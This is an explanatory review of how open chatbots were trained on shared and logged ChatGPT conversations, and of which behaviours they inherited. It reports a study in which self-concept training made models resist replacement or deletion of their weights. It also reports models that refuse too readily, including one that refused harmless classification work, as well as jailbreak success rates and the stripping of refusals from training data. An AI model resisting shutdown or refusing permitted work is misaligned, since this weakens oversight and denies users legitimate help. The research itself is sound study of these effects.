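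### How Vicuna learned from shared chats

In March 2023, LLaMA, a language model from Meta, could continue a text but had no training as a chatbot. LMSYS, a research group with members from Berkeley and other universities, fine-tuned it on ShareGPT conversations to make Vicuna. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes the recipe:

1. The team downloaded about 70,000 conversations through ShareGPT's public interface.
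2. It converted the web pages to Markdown, a simple text format for headings, lists and code.
3. It removed conversations that it considered inappropriate or of low quality.
4. It cut long conversations into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens, the longest input that the training allowed.
5. It trained the model to predict the chatbot's replies but not the users' messages.

The training took one day on eight GPUs, and the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300.

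The group's software, FastChat, includes a cleaning script, though this version may be later than the one used for the first Vicuna. The script deletes leftovers from the web page, such as "Copy code", and drops very short chats and chats that used plugins. It also drops every conversation that contains "openai" or "chatgpt", presumably so that the model won't introduce itself as ChatGPT.

That rule removes some of the chats that people like to publish. On r/ChatGPT, the most common kind of playful post asked for the chatbot's opinions, often about itself, and many such chats would mention its name. Vicuna's training data may therefore have contained fewer of these chats than ShareGPT did. The rule would also remove ordinary programming questions about OpenAI's products, and LMSYS didn't report how many conversations the rule removed.

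Splitting long conversations into pieces preserves their influence on training. At ShareGPT's average lengths, an exchange has about 440 tokens, so one piece holds four or five exchanges. A conversation with ten exchanges becomes three training examples, two of which start mid-conversation, without the earlier text that the user may be referring to. If people prefer to share long conversations, the training examples will reflect that preference.

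The training lowers the model's negative log-likelihood, the same measure as in WildChat's coverage test, but counts only the reply tokens and uses the user's messages as context. Based on the average lengths in each corpus, replies make up about 79% of the tokens in ShareGPT and 60% in WildChat, so a million tokens of ShareGPT contain more text for the model to imitate than a million tokens of WildChat.

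Users' decisions to share can therefore affect both the questions a model is trained on and the replies it learns to imitate. Those replies will be better than ChatGPT's average if people share its best answers and leave out the dull ones, but worse if they share its funniest mistakes.

### Koala's choices and the many versions of ShareGPT

Koala, which another Berkeley group released in April 2023, also began with LLaMA and ShareGPT, but its developers cleaned the data more strictly. They removed all non-English conversations and kept only one copy of each repeated user query, which reduced about 60,000 conversations to 30,000. In FastChat, the Vicuna team's code, filtering by language is optional, and two conversations count as duplicates only if both the opening message and the first reply match. If two people sent ChatGPT the same prompt and got different answers, FastChat would keep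 both conversations, while Koala's rule would keep one.

Koala performed slightly worse than Vicuna in public tests, according to *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023). But Koala's developers also trained it on other public dialogue datasets, so the result is weak evidence about which data-cleaning method was better.

Two models "trained on ShareGPT" may have learned from quite different data, because LMSYS never released Vicuna's training data and later studies used whatever copy of ShareGPT they could find. *SoFA* (2024) used one with 86,000 conversations, while *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) used a public copy that someone had already cleaned. LMSYS itself moved to a set of 125,000 conversations, which became 257,000 pieces after splitting. The pieces averaged 2.9 exchanges each, which implies about six exchanges per conversation.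 The copy that Zhao and colleagues measured averaged 3.51 exchanges per conversation.

### Results on MT-bench in 2023

LMSYS first tested Vicuna by having GPT-4 score its answers to 80 questions. Vicuna got 638 points and ChatGPT got 693, which is where the claim of "90% of ChatGPT's quality" came from. LMSYS called this test "fun and non-scientific" and soon replaced it.

The replacement was MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores every reply on a ten-point scale. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, checked GPT-4's preferences against those of human experts. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4 was worse at judging mathematics, where a wrong answer could mislead it even on problems it could solve.

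Zhao and colleagues trained WildLlama by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on WildChat conversations from April to mid-July 2023, using Vicuna's code and settings. On MT-bench, WildLlama scored 6.35 and Vicuna 6.13. Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which had further training on human preferences, scored 6.26.

Most of WildLlama's lead came from the follow-up questions, where it scored 5.90 to Vicuna's 5.57. On the opening questions, it scored 6.80 to Vicuna's 6.68. This is a little surprising, since ShareGPT has longer conversations and should provide more examples of follow-ups to learn from.

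WildLlama's lead is also small. When GPT-4 compared its replies directly with Vicuna's, WildLlama won 31%, lost 20% and tied the rest. Among 160 replies, that is about 50 wins and 32 losses, and two equally good models would produce a margin that large about one time in twenty. The paper identifies the Vicuna model only as "Vicuna 7B". If this was an early version, it started from the older LLaMA, a disadvantage unrelated to ShareGPT.

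Zheng and colleagues did a similar test with LMSYS-Chat-1M. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and another on 39,000 conversations in which users had voted for an open model's answer.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before chat training | None | 42.4 | 3.95 |
| Trained on ShareGPT (Vicuna) | 370 million | 49.8 | 6.17 |
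| Trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, proprietary models' answers | 33 million | 47.7 | 6.03 |
| Trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, upvoted open models' answers | 19 million | 45.0 | 5.86 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

Zheng and colleagues inferred from the similar MT-bench scores that the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M are about as good as ShareGPT's. It may seem impressive that the second model nearly matched Vicuna with an eleventh of the training tokens, but MT-bench is not very sensitive to the amount of data. In the MT-bench paper, the same group had trained three versions of the original 7-billion-parameter Vicuna:

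- The version trained on all 370 million tokens scored 6.00.
- The version trained on only one exchange from each piece, 184 million tokens in total, scored 6.04.
- The version trained on 3,000 selected GPT-4 conversations, with 4.8 million tokens, scored 5.95.

Cutting the data to less than a seventieth of its size barely lowered the MT-bench score, although the MMLU score fell from 47.1 to 37.3. The second version's result also suggests that the later exchanges in shared conversations, which set them apart from most logged ones, didn't help on MT-bench.

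The two models trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M differ by 0.17 points, slightly more than the 0.14 between the better one and Vicuna. Selecting conversations answered by different models on the same website therefore made about as much difference as switching from a log to a shared corpus. Both gaps are small compared with the improvement of about two points from each of the three sets of conversations. Zheng and colleagues warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may also contain some of the test questions, which would raise the scores of models trained on it.

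### A larger gap on AlpacaEval 2

*AlpacaEval 2* has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge model compares the tested model's answer with a reference model's, here GPT-4-Turbo's, and picks the better one. The *length-controlled* win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a newer Meta model, on several public datasets. The version trained on ShareGPT had a length-controlled win rate of 6.98%, compared with 14.75% for the one trained on WildChat. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions with an older GPT-4 as the reference, the win rates were 6.9% and 11.7%.

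*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found the same order on AlpacaEval 2, with 9.73% for ShareGPT and 14.62% for WildChat. The WildChat score was nearly the same in both studies, but the ShareGPT score was almost three points lower in the later one, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

Arena-Hard may also favour models trained on logs. Zheng and colleagues took the 200 questions in an earlier version from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so they resemble what people type into a free chatbot website.

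### What differed besides sharing

*PiKa* compares a model trained on 112,000 ShareGPT conversations with one trained on 652,000 WildChat conversations, nearly six times as many. About half of WildChat is not in English, so it has closer to three times as much English data. WildChat's conversations also date from later on average, and some of its replies come from versions of GPT-4 that didn't exist when people were using ShareGPT.

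The number of conversations alone can't explain these scores. Yin and colleagues also trained the model on UltraChat, a synthetic dataset of 208,000 conversations, and it scored 6.70%, slightly below the ShareGPT model. The model trained on their own dataset of only 30,000 synthetic examples scored 32.82%.

The effect of the answering model is easier to measure. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, had more than 50 open models write new replies to WildChat's prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations each, changing only the model that had written the replies:

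| Answering model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-bench | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.00% | 6.86 | 0.30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 25.14% | 6.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.91% | 6.23 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.12% | 6.26 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.26% | 6.03 | 0.30 |
| Command R+ 104B | 13.44% | 6.05 | 0.32 |

With the same source of prompts and the same number of conversations, the AlpacaEval scores differ by almost 28 points. The gap between ShareGPT and WildChat in *PiKa* was less than eight. The two studies used different judges and base models, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a difference in the models that wrote the answers could easily account for the gap in *PiKa*.

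It is hard to predict which model's replies will make the best training data. Command R+ is the largest of the six answering models, but training on its replies produced the lowest AlpacaEval score. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B have almost the same AlpacaEval score, but the model trained on Qwen's replies did far better than the one trained on Llama's. Feuer and Hegde attribute much of this to how complete, clear and well organised the replies are. The trained models' scores hardly vary on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with objectively correct answers.

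The researchers also tested different amounts of data, from 100,000 to 500,000 conversations. Scores kept rising with more data for most answering models, but with the original GPT replies the gains tapered off fairly early. WildChat's size therefore probably explains only part of its lead over ShareGPT.

### Training mixes since 2025

Developers can keep a corpus's prompts and replace its replies with another model's. Feuer and Hegde did this in Re-Wild, a training mix that includes 246,750 WildChat conversations with replies from Qwen2.5 72B. The mix also has 99,800 knowledge questions and 20,000 algebra problems. A model trained on Re-Wild did better on average across nine tests than one trained on Tülu 3, a mix from Ai2 with about two and a half times as many examples.

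The Tülu mixes moved from shared chats to logs. The first, which *How Far Can Camels Go?* introduced in 2023, included ShareGPT. Tülu 3, from late 2024, includes WildChat instead. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) still describes ShareGPT as widely adopted for fine-tuning, but this reflects past use and doesn't show that new mixes contain it. *Magpie* and *PiKa* use ShareGPT and WildChat only as baselines for synthetic data.

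Someone who plans to replace the replies anyway needs to know whether shared or logged prompts make better training material. The choice of prompts can make a large difference. Yin and colleagues compared sets of 10,000 examples with prompts of different difficulty, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 21.86% with the easiest prompts to 31.01% with the hardest. Shared prompts could therefore be better if people tend to share chats that begin with harder questions, but logged prompts could be better if people tend to share one-line jokes.

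### An experiment with matched prompts

No published study appears to have trained models on matched shared and logged prompts with all the replies generated by one model. ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations and WildChat-4.8M could supply the prompts, since both are dated and they overlap from May 2023 to July 2025. ShareGPT would be a poor choice because it lacks comparable dates and exists in many inconsistent copies.

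The experiment could go as follows:

1. Take the opening messages of English conversations from both corpora. Leave out follow-ups, because users wrote them in response to the original replies. A request to "shorten the second one" makes no sense if the new reply offers only one option.
2. Remove near-duplicates, scripted prompts and test questions from both sets with the same rules.
3. Draw 40,000 prompts from each, with equal numbers from every month.
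4. Have one model answer all 80,000 prompts with the same settings.
5. Fine-tune the same base model on each set at least three times, with a different random order of examples each time.
6. Test the models on questions from neither corpus, and on unused prompts from both.

The researchers should not match the prompts by topic or length in the main comparison, because the experiment is meant to measure, among other things, the effect of people preferring to share conversations of certain topics and lengths. A second run with matched topics could show how much of any difference comes from the mix of topics.

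Two more models, trained on the original replies to the same prompts, would help to show whether the replies matter too:

| Model | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | ShareChat | New |
| B | WildChat | New |
| C | ShareChat | Original |
| D | WildChat | Original |

The difference between A and B comes from the prompts. If C and D differ by much more than A and B, the original replies must also contribute. Users sharing the replies they liked could explain part of that contribution, but only if both sets of original replies came from the same versions of ChatGPT. Otherwise, the difference between C and D would again mostly reflect different answering models.

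The whole experiment would need only around 60 GPU-hours, not counting the judging of the answers. Feuer and Hegde used about 10,000 GPU-hours to have each of more than 50 models reply to roughly a million conversations, or about 200 GPU-hours per million conversations. At that rate, 80,000 replies would take about 16 GPU-hours, though a large model would need more. Training on 250,000 conversations took them about 22 GPU-hours, so twelve runs on 40,000 conversations each would take about 42.

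The comparison might still fail to detect a small effect. Yin and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.6 to 1.5 points for their AlpacaEval scores. If two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 points, a gap of less than three or four points between them could be due to chance, even before counting differences between training runs. Some of the tests should also have objectively correct answers, because a judge model may give one style higher scores regardless of quality.

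A clear difference between A and B would show that the prompts in one corpus are better for training, which is enough for someone choosing between the two. It wouldn't prove that sharing caused the difference, because the prompts would still come from different groups of users.

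## Testing which behaviours a trained model inherits

A model fine-tuned on shared conversations can inherit behaviour from two sources. It can learn a style, a habit of refusing some requests and a description of itself from the model that wrote the answers. The users who published the conversations also affect its behaviour, because they decide which requests it sees in training and how often. If the trained model writes long answers full of lists, it probably got that from ChatGPT. If it is better at talking like a pirate than at fixing spreadsheet formulas, the reason may be what people like to share.

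Users can select replies as well as situations. Suppose people send ChatGPT the same prompt 1,000 times and get a bizarre reply 20 times. If they publish one in 10 of the bizarre replies and one in 200 of the others, the corpus gets 2 bizarre replies and about 5 ordinary ones. In general, for a prompt x and a reply y,

share of y among published replies to x = p(y given x) × s(x, y) ÷ average of s over all replies to x,

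where p is the answering model's probability of giving that reply and s is the sharing rate. If people choose by the prompt alone, s is the same for every reply and cancels out. The published replies are then a fair sample of the answering model's replies to that prompt, however odd the mix of prompts is. If people choose by the reply, a perfect imitator of the corpus would be bizarre 29% of the time on this prompt, compared with ChatGPT's 2%.

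To find where a behaviour came from, researchers can change one ingredient of the training at a time:

| Compare the trained model with | A difference points to |
|---|---|
| The base model before fine-tuning | The fine-tuning as a whole |
| A model trained on the same prompts with another chatbot's replies | The answering model |
| A model trained on logged prompts with new replies, when the shared prompts also have new replies from the same chatbot | The situations that users shared |
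| A model trained on the same prompts with new replies from the same chatbot | The replies that users chose to share |

The last comparison needs a chatbot that researchers can still run in the same version, which rules out the ChatGPT of early 2023.

### Style and length

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested what models learn from ChatGPT's replies. Their main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, had about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

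About 70 paid raters compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The trained models had become very similar to ChatGPT in style:

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT reply | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
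| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's reply | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's reply | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

ChatGPT gives different replies to the same prompt, so the column for a second ChatGPT reply shows roughly how close an imitator could get. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the distance the model covered.

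The models did much worse on facts. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before training on ShareGPT-Mix and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on MMLU and a coding test stayed flat or fell. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both answered a question about machine learning with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was entirely wrong, which raters without expert knowledge could easily miss.

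Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may reflect a change in style. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer, and models trained on ShareGPT-Mix learn to write full replies. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the model on 6,000 short questions and answers resembling the test, its score rose to 27. They concluded that imitation works for tasks that the data cover well. If so, people's sharing habits would influence which tasks a model becomes good at. But the model also learned from those 6,000 examples to answer in a few words, which may explain part of the gain.

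Later results partly contradict the claim that imitation brings style without ability. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, training a LLaMA model of the same size on ShareGPT alone raised its score from 42.3 to 49.3 on MMLU, from 14.5 to 27.0 on school mathematics and from 28.6 to 34.1 on coding. Vicuna also gained about seven points on MMLU in LMSYS's tests. It is unclear why the earlier study found no such gains. The learning rate it reports, 0.002, is about a hundred times the usual rate for fine-tuning LLaMA and, if not a misprint, could have damaged the models' existing knowledge.

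*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then reported open models that matched or beat the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on several benchmarks. These models had better base models and training methods as well as better data, so imitation alone did not close the gap with GPT-3.5. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' other conclusion that improving the base model helps more than adding imitation data.

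The finding about style has held up better. In Feuer and Hegde's experiment, changing only the model that wrote the answers greatly affected AlpacaEval 2 scores but barely affected scores on a test with objectively correct answers.

### Longer answers and the judges who prefer them

The Tülu study, *How Far Can Camels Go?*, also contains an early version of the replacement test. Two of its training sets, Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, use the same 52,002 instructions, but an older OpenAI model wrote the replies in Alpaca and GPT-4 wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca. GPT-4's replies were 2.5 times as long, at 162 tokens on average. LLaMA models trained on the two sets had almost the same MMLU scores, 45.0 for Alpaca and 46.9 for GPT4-Alpaca. On the first version of AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's replies with those of the older OpenAI model, the win rate was 21.9% for Alpaca and 63.1% for GPT4-Alpaca.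 No users had published these conversations, so the difference must come from the answering model, and perhaps also from GPT-4's tendency to favour replies like its own.

Of the 12 datasets compared in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, ShareGPT had the longest replies, averaging 358 tokens, and produced the highest win rate as judged by GPT-4, 70.5%. Across models trained on different datasets, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's replies. The paper doesn't conclude that GPT-4 merely counts tokens, since GPT-4 performs well on other tasks. But the 13-billion-parameter model trained on ShareGPT had a higher win rate than a Tülu model five times its size, even though the Tülu model scored higher on all five of the study's tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages and coding.

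An inherited habit of writing long replies could also explain a drop in scores on TydiQA, which tests question answering from a given passage in 11 languages. Training on ShareGPT cut the smaller model's score from 43.2 to 30.5. The study suggests that the model forgot other languages because its training data was almost all English. But TydiQA scores replies by their word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply loses points. GPT4-Alpaca lowered the score more than Alpaca did (to 23.5 rather than 31.1), although both datasets use the same instructions. Counting a reply as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere would separate the effect of forgetting from that of wordiness.

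These results show that models learn to write long replies from the chatbot whose replies they were trained on, but they don't show whether people's choices about what to share add to the length. To test this, researchers could have one chatbot answer a set of prompts several times, ask people which replies they would post, and train one model on those replies and another on replies picked at random. If the first model writes longer answers to new prompts than the second, people's choices have added to the length.

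### What the model calls itself

A model trained on ChatGPT's replies may tell users that it is ChatGPT or that OpenAI made it. Vicuna's cleaning rule about these two names was presumably meant to prevent this. Other companies' chatbots have made this mistake in public. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to OpenAI's developer pages, and ByteDance's Seed identified itself as GPT.

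Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, call this identity confusion and tested 27 models for it with 77 questions about who they were and who had created them. They questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and Chinese models in English. Seven models (26%) gave at least one confused answer, most commonly by naming the wrong creator. Testing stopped at a model's first confused answer, so the study did not measure how often each model made the mistake. Spark answered every question correctly, which suggests that iFlytek had fixed the problem. A model that gives the right name may therefore still have learned from ChatGPT's replies.

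Li and colleagues attribute the confusion to hallucination rather than copying, because the confused models' word patterns differed from those of the models they identified themselves as. This is good evidence that the companies had not simply renamed ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence about training data, because a model can learn the sentence "I am ChatGPT" from a few hundred conversations and still write differently from ChatGPT. The researchers themselves list references to other models in training data as a possible source of confusion. They found confusion in 4 of 16 models trained on public datasets and 3 of 14 trained on private ones, but they did not test Vicuna or single out ShareGPT, so their result can't show what ShareGPT contributes. Some of their counts are also inconsistent. For example, the text gives two affected proprietary models and a table gives three.

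Made-up names would provide a better test. Researchers could replace "ChatGPT" with "Marlin" and "OpenAI" with a fictional company throughout the replies in a shared corpus, then train a base model on the edited corpus. A model that calls itself Marlin must have learned the name there, while one that still calls itself ChatGPT learned that name earlier, probably from web pages about chatbots. To test the effect of users' choices about which conversations to share, the researchers could train on equally large samples from a shared corpus and a log, with all the replies from one model. In many playful posts on r/ChatGPT, users ask the chatbot about itself, so shared conversations may contain more self-descriptions than ordinary ones.

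A self-description may also affect more than what a model calls itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on different accounts of what "I" refers to. One account identified the model with its weights, the numbers that training produces, and another with the particular copy now running. They presented each account in 1,200 short dialogues, which they had screened for any preference, intention or value judgment.

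The training nevertheless changed what the models chose in invented scenarios. Models taught that they were their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Models taught that they were the running copy became 52 points more likely to reject a proposal to end that copy. When told that an identical copy existed elsewhere, the original models described the copy as themselves less than 1% of the time, compared with 70% for models that identified with their weights.

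This is only indirect evidence about shared corpora, because Hao and Ho used only consistent self-descriptions written for the experiment. ChatGPT's remarks about itself in ShareGPT are scattered among tens of thousands of other conversations and may contradict one another. The experiment also used one training run per model and account, and the models only chose between written options. A closer test would mix the same 1,200 dialogues into 50,000 ordinary conversations, making up 2.3% of the data, and check whether the choices still change.

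### Refusals and the versions without them

ShareGPT includes ChatGPT's refusals, so a model trained on them can learn what to refuse and how to word it. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford compares this to a big brother teaching a little brother. Hartford made models without inherited refusals, arguing that OpenAI's values are not everyone's, that refusals interfere with legitimate uses such as writing novels with violent characters, and that people should control the software on their own computers. Hartford also argued that developers who want to add their own rules need a model without someone else's.

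Hartford describes removing refusals and "biased answers" from the WizardLM dataset with a script adapted from earlier work on Vicuna's data, and says the process for Vicuna is the same. In one removed example, the chatbot had refused a harmless puzzle about hiding a spy's message in a list of quotations, on the grounds that it was espionage. The resulting datasets have "unfiltered" in their names even though refusals were filtered out.

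Removing refusals from training data may lead a model to invent answers, because some of those refusals are *cannot* refusals. Von Recum and colleagues cite research in which adding examples of this kind taught models to decline unanswerable questions. Compliant models are useful in safety research, however. An uncensored relative of Vicuna wrote the examples in AdvBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests.

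Hartford reports that the new model is "much more compliant" but gives no refusal rates. The Tülu study provides better evidence that refusals pass from one model to another. It prompted models to write hateful text about various groups and measured how often they did:

| Model | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B before training | 82.6% |
| Trained on datasets written by people | 76.9% |
| Trained on Alpaca | 58.1% |
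| Trained on ShareGPT | 2.5% |
| Trained on GPT4-Alpaca | 1.2% |
| ChatGPT | 27.7% |
| GPT-4 | 10.6% |

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have the same instructions, so the drop from 58.1% to 1.2% comes from their different replies. ShareGPT has almost the same effect as GPT4-Alpaca, which contains no shared conversations, so users' choices are not needed to explain ShareGPT's effect. Gudibande and colleagues likewise found that their models' output became less toxic as they added imitation data.

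The trained models produced less toxic text than ChatGPT. *How Far Can Camels Go?* suggests that they had learned to refuse too readily and declined anything moderately toxic, while OpenAI's models balanced refusing against helping. If so, a model can learn to write refusals without learning when they are appropriate.

To measure what the refusals contribute, researchers could train one model on all of ShareGPT, a second on ShareGPT without the refusals, and a third on ShareGPT with the same number of ordinary conversations on similar topics removed instead. The third model is necessary because deleting a refusal also deletes the user's request, which changes the situations the data covers. Researchers should test all three models on harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and unanswerable questions.

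### Vicuna and deliberate attacks

Vicuna often failed when people deliberately tried to get around its refusals. In their 2023 paper on LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues collected 50 jailbreak conversations, taking five from each of ten models. They gave the prompts to several models and counted how many replies OpenAI's moderation service flagged:

| Model | Flagged replies |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 16% |
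| Claude 2 | 18% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 34% |
| Vicuna 13B | 66% |
| Alpaca 13B | 74% |

This version of Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat started from the same base model, so the gap between 66% and 16% must come from their later training. Vicuna learned from shared conversations, while Llama 2 Chat learned from Meta's own data and also had extensive safety training, so the comparison alone can't show that shared conversations made Vicuna unsafe.

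Alpaca's results suggest that the shared conversations didn't cause Vicuna's high rate of flagged replies. Alpaca had neither shared conversations nor safety training, and it gave flagged replies in 37 of the 50 cases, compared with Vicuna's 33. A difference of four could easily be chance. Alpaca has an older base model, but the simplest explanation for both high rates is that neither model had safety training, and Zheng and colleagues explain them the same way.

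Vicuna's rate is also about twice that of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which belong to the same families as the models whose replies it imitated. Its training seems to have passed on their refusals of plain requests better than their resistance to deliberate attacks. Users might have contributed to this if they published successful jailbreaks and left out failed ones. But the copy of ShareGPT that Zhao and colleagues measured can't have contained many of either, since the moderation service flagged only 0.16% of its user messages.

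The 50 conversations are a small and deliberately difficult set, so 66% is not Vicuna's failure rate in ordinary use. The LMSYS-Chat-1M logs show a similar gap between the two models. Vicuna 13B had 85 conversations with a flagged reply for every 100 with a flagged user message, and Llama 2 Chat 13B had 6. Different people wrote those prompts, so this is weaker evidence than the test with identical prompts.

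Safety training can also make a model refuse legitimate tasks. When Zheng and colleagues asked models to classify harmful messages, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat refused nearly every task and scored 0.00, while the Vicuna model of the same size scored 0.35. A low rate of flagged replies therefore doesn't show that a model refuses only when it should.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by extending the matched-prompt experiment. They would give the same safety training to a copy of each of the two models trained on new replies, then test how well all four models resist attacks. If both copies resist and both originals fail, the missing safety training was the cause. If the model trained on shared prompts is still easier to attack after safety training, the situations that users shared are part of the cause.

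### Whether striking chats make a model strange

If people prefer to publish strange conversations, a model trained on them might behave strangely in ordinary ones, for example by joking in reply to a tax question or claiming to have feelings when asked for a recipe. There seems to be no direct evidence either way, because the studies of models trained on ShareGPT measured knowledge, style and safety, but not whether the models behaved strangely unprompted.

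The reason to expect this is that a small amount of data can change a model. Gudibande and colleagues raised a model's score on factual questions by seven points with only 6,000 examples, and training on Hao and Ho's 1,200 dialogues changed choices that the dialogues never mentioned. If a tenth of 50,000 shared conversations were strange, a model trained on them would see 5,000 strange ones. What it learned from those could spread to other situations, as the self-descriptions did.

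The main argument against expecting a model to inherit strange behaviour from shared conversations is that training teaches it which reply fits which request. If users ask for a pirate and get one, the model learns to talk like a pirate on request. Extra examples should make it better at the role without making it use pirate speech in a cover letter. Strange behaviour becomes more likely when users select strange replies to plain requests, because nothing in the request explains the strangeness. People tend to publish such replies, for example when a chatbot suddenly insults someone who asked about the weather.

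Strange conversations may also be rare. Gudibande and colleagues reviewed examples from ShareGPT-Mix by hand and classified 31% as requests to generate text, 16% as general questions, 16% as coding, 8% as brainstorming and only 6% as chat. Strange conversations could belong to any of these categories, but they do not dominate the collection.

Vicuna's cleaning script drops many conversations about ChatGPT itself, and users of *sharetrawl* must agree to apply their own filtering and safety measures before training on its data. Filters for harmful content may still miss conversations that are odd but harmless.

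Developers can also mix in other data. ShareGPT supplied about a third of the examples in the first Tülu mix, but its replies are so long that they made up roughly 86% of the text the models were trained to generate. Even so, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 14 points lower than the win rate of the model trained on ShareGPT alone, so a modest amount of other text weakened ShareGPT's influence. Later training on people's preferences could weaken it further, though Vicuna had no such training.

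An experiment could simulate sharing with an open model that researchers can run as often as they like. They would have it answer a large set of logged prompts ten times each and ask people which conversations they would post. Then they would build three training sets of equal size:

- **Ordinary:** random prompts with random replies.
- **Striking prompts:** the prompts that people most wanted to post, with random replies.
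- **Striking replies:** the same striking prompts, with the replies that people chose.

After fine-tuning a base model on each set, the researchers would ask all three models plain questions. Raters who don't know which model wrote each reply would mark any joke, persona, quarrel or claim of feelings that the question didn't call for. Such replies may be rare, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.1% and 0.3% would require about 8,000 replies per model. The researchers should also repeat the test after ordinary preference training, since few developers would now release a model without it. People may not post what they say they would, so conversations that users actually published would be a useful second check.

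If only the model trained on striking replies is strange, developers can keep shared prompts and have another model write new replies, as some already do for other reasons. If striking prompts are enough to make a model strange, developers would also have to change the mix of prompts.
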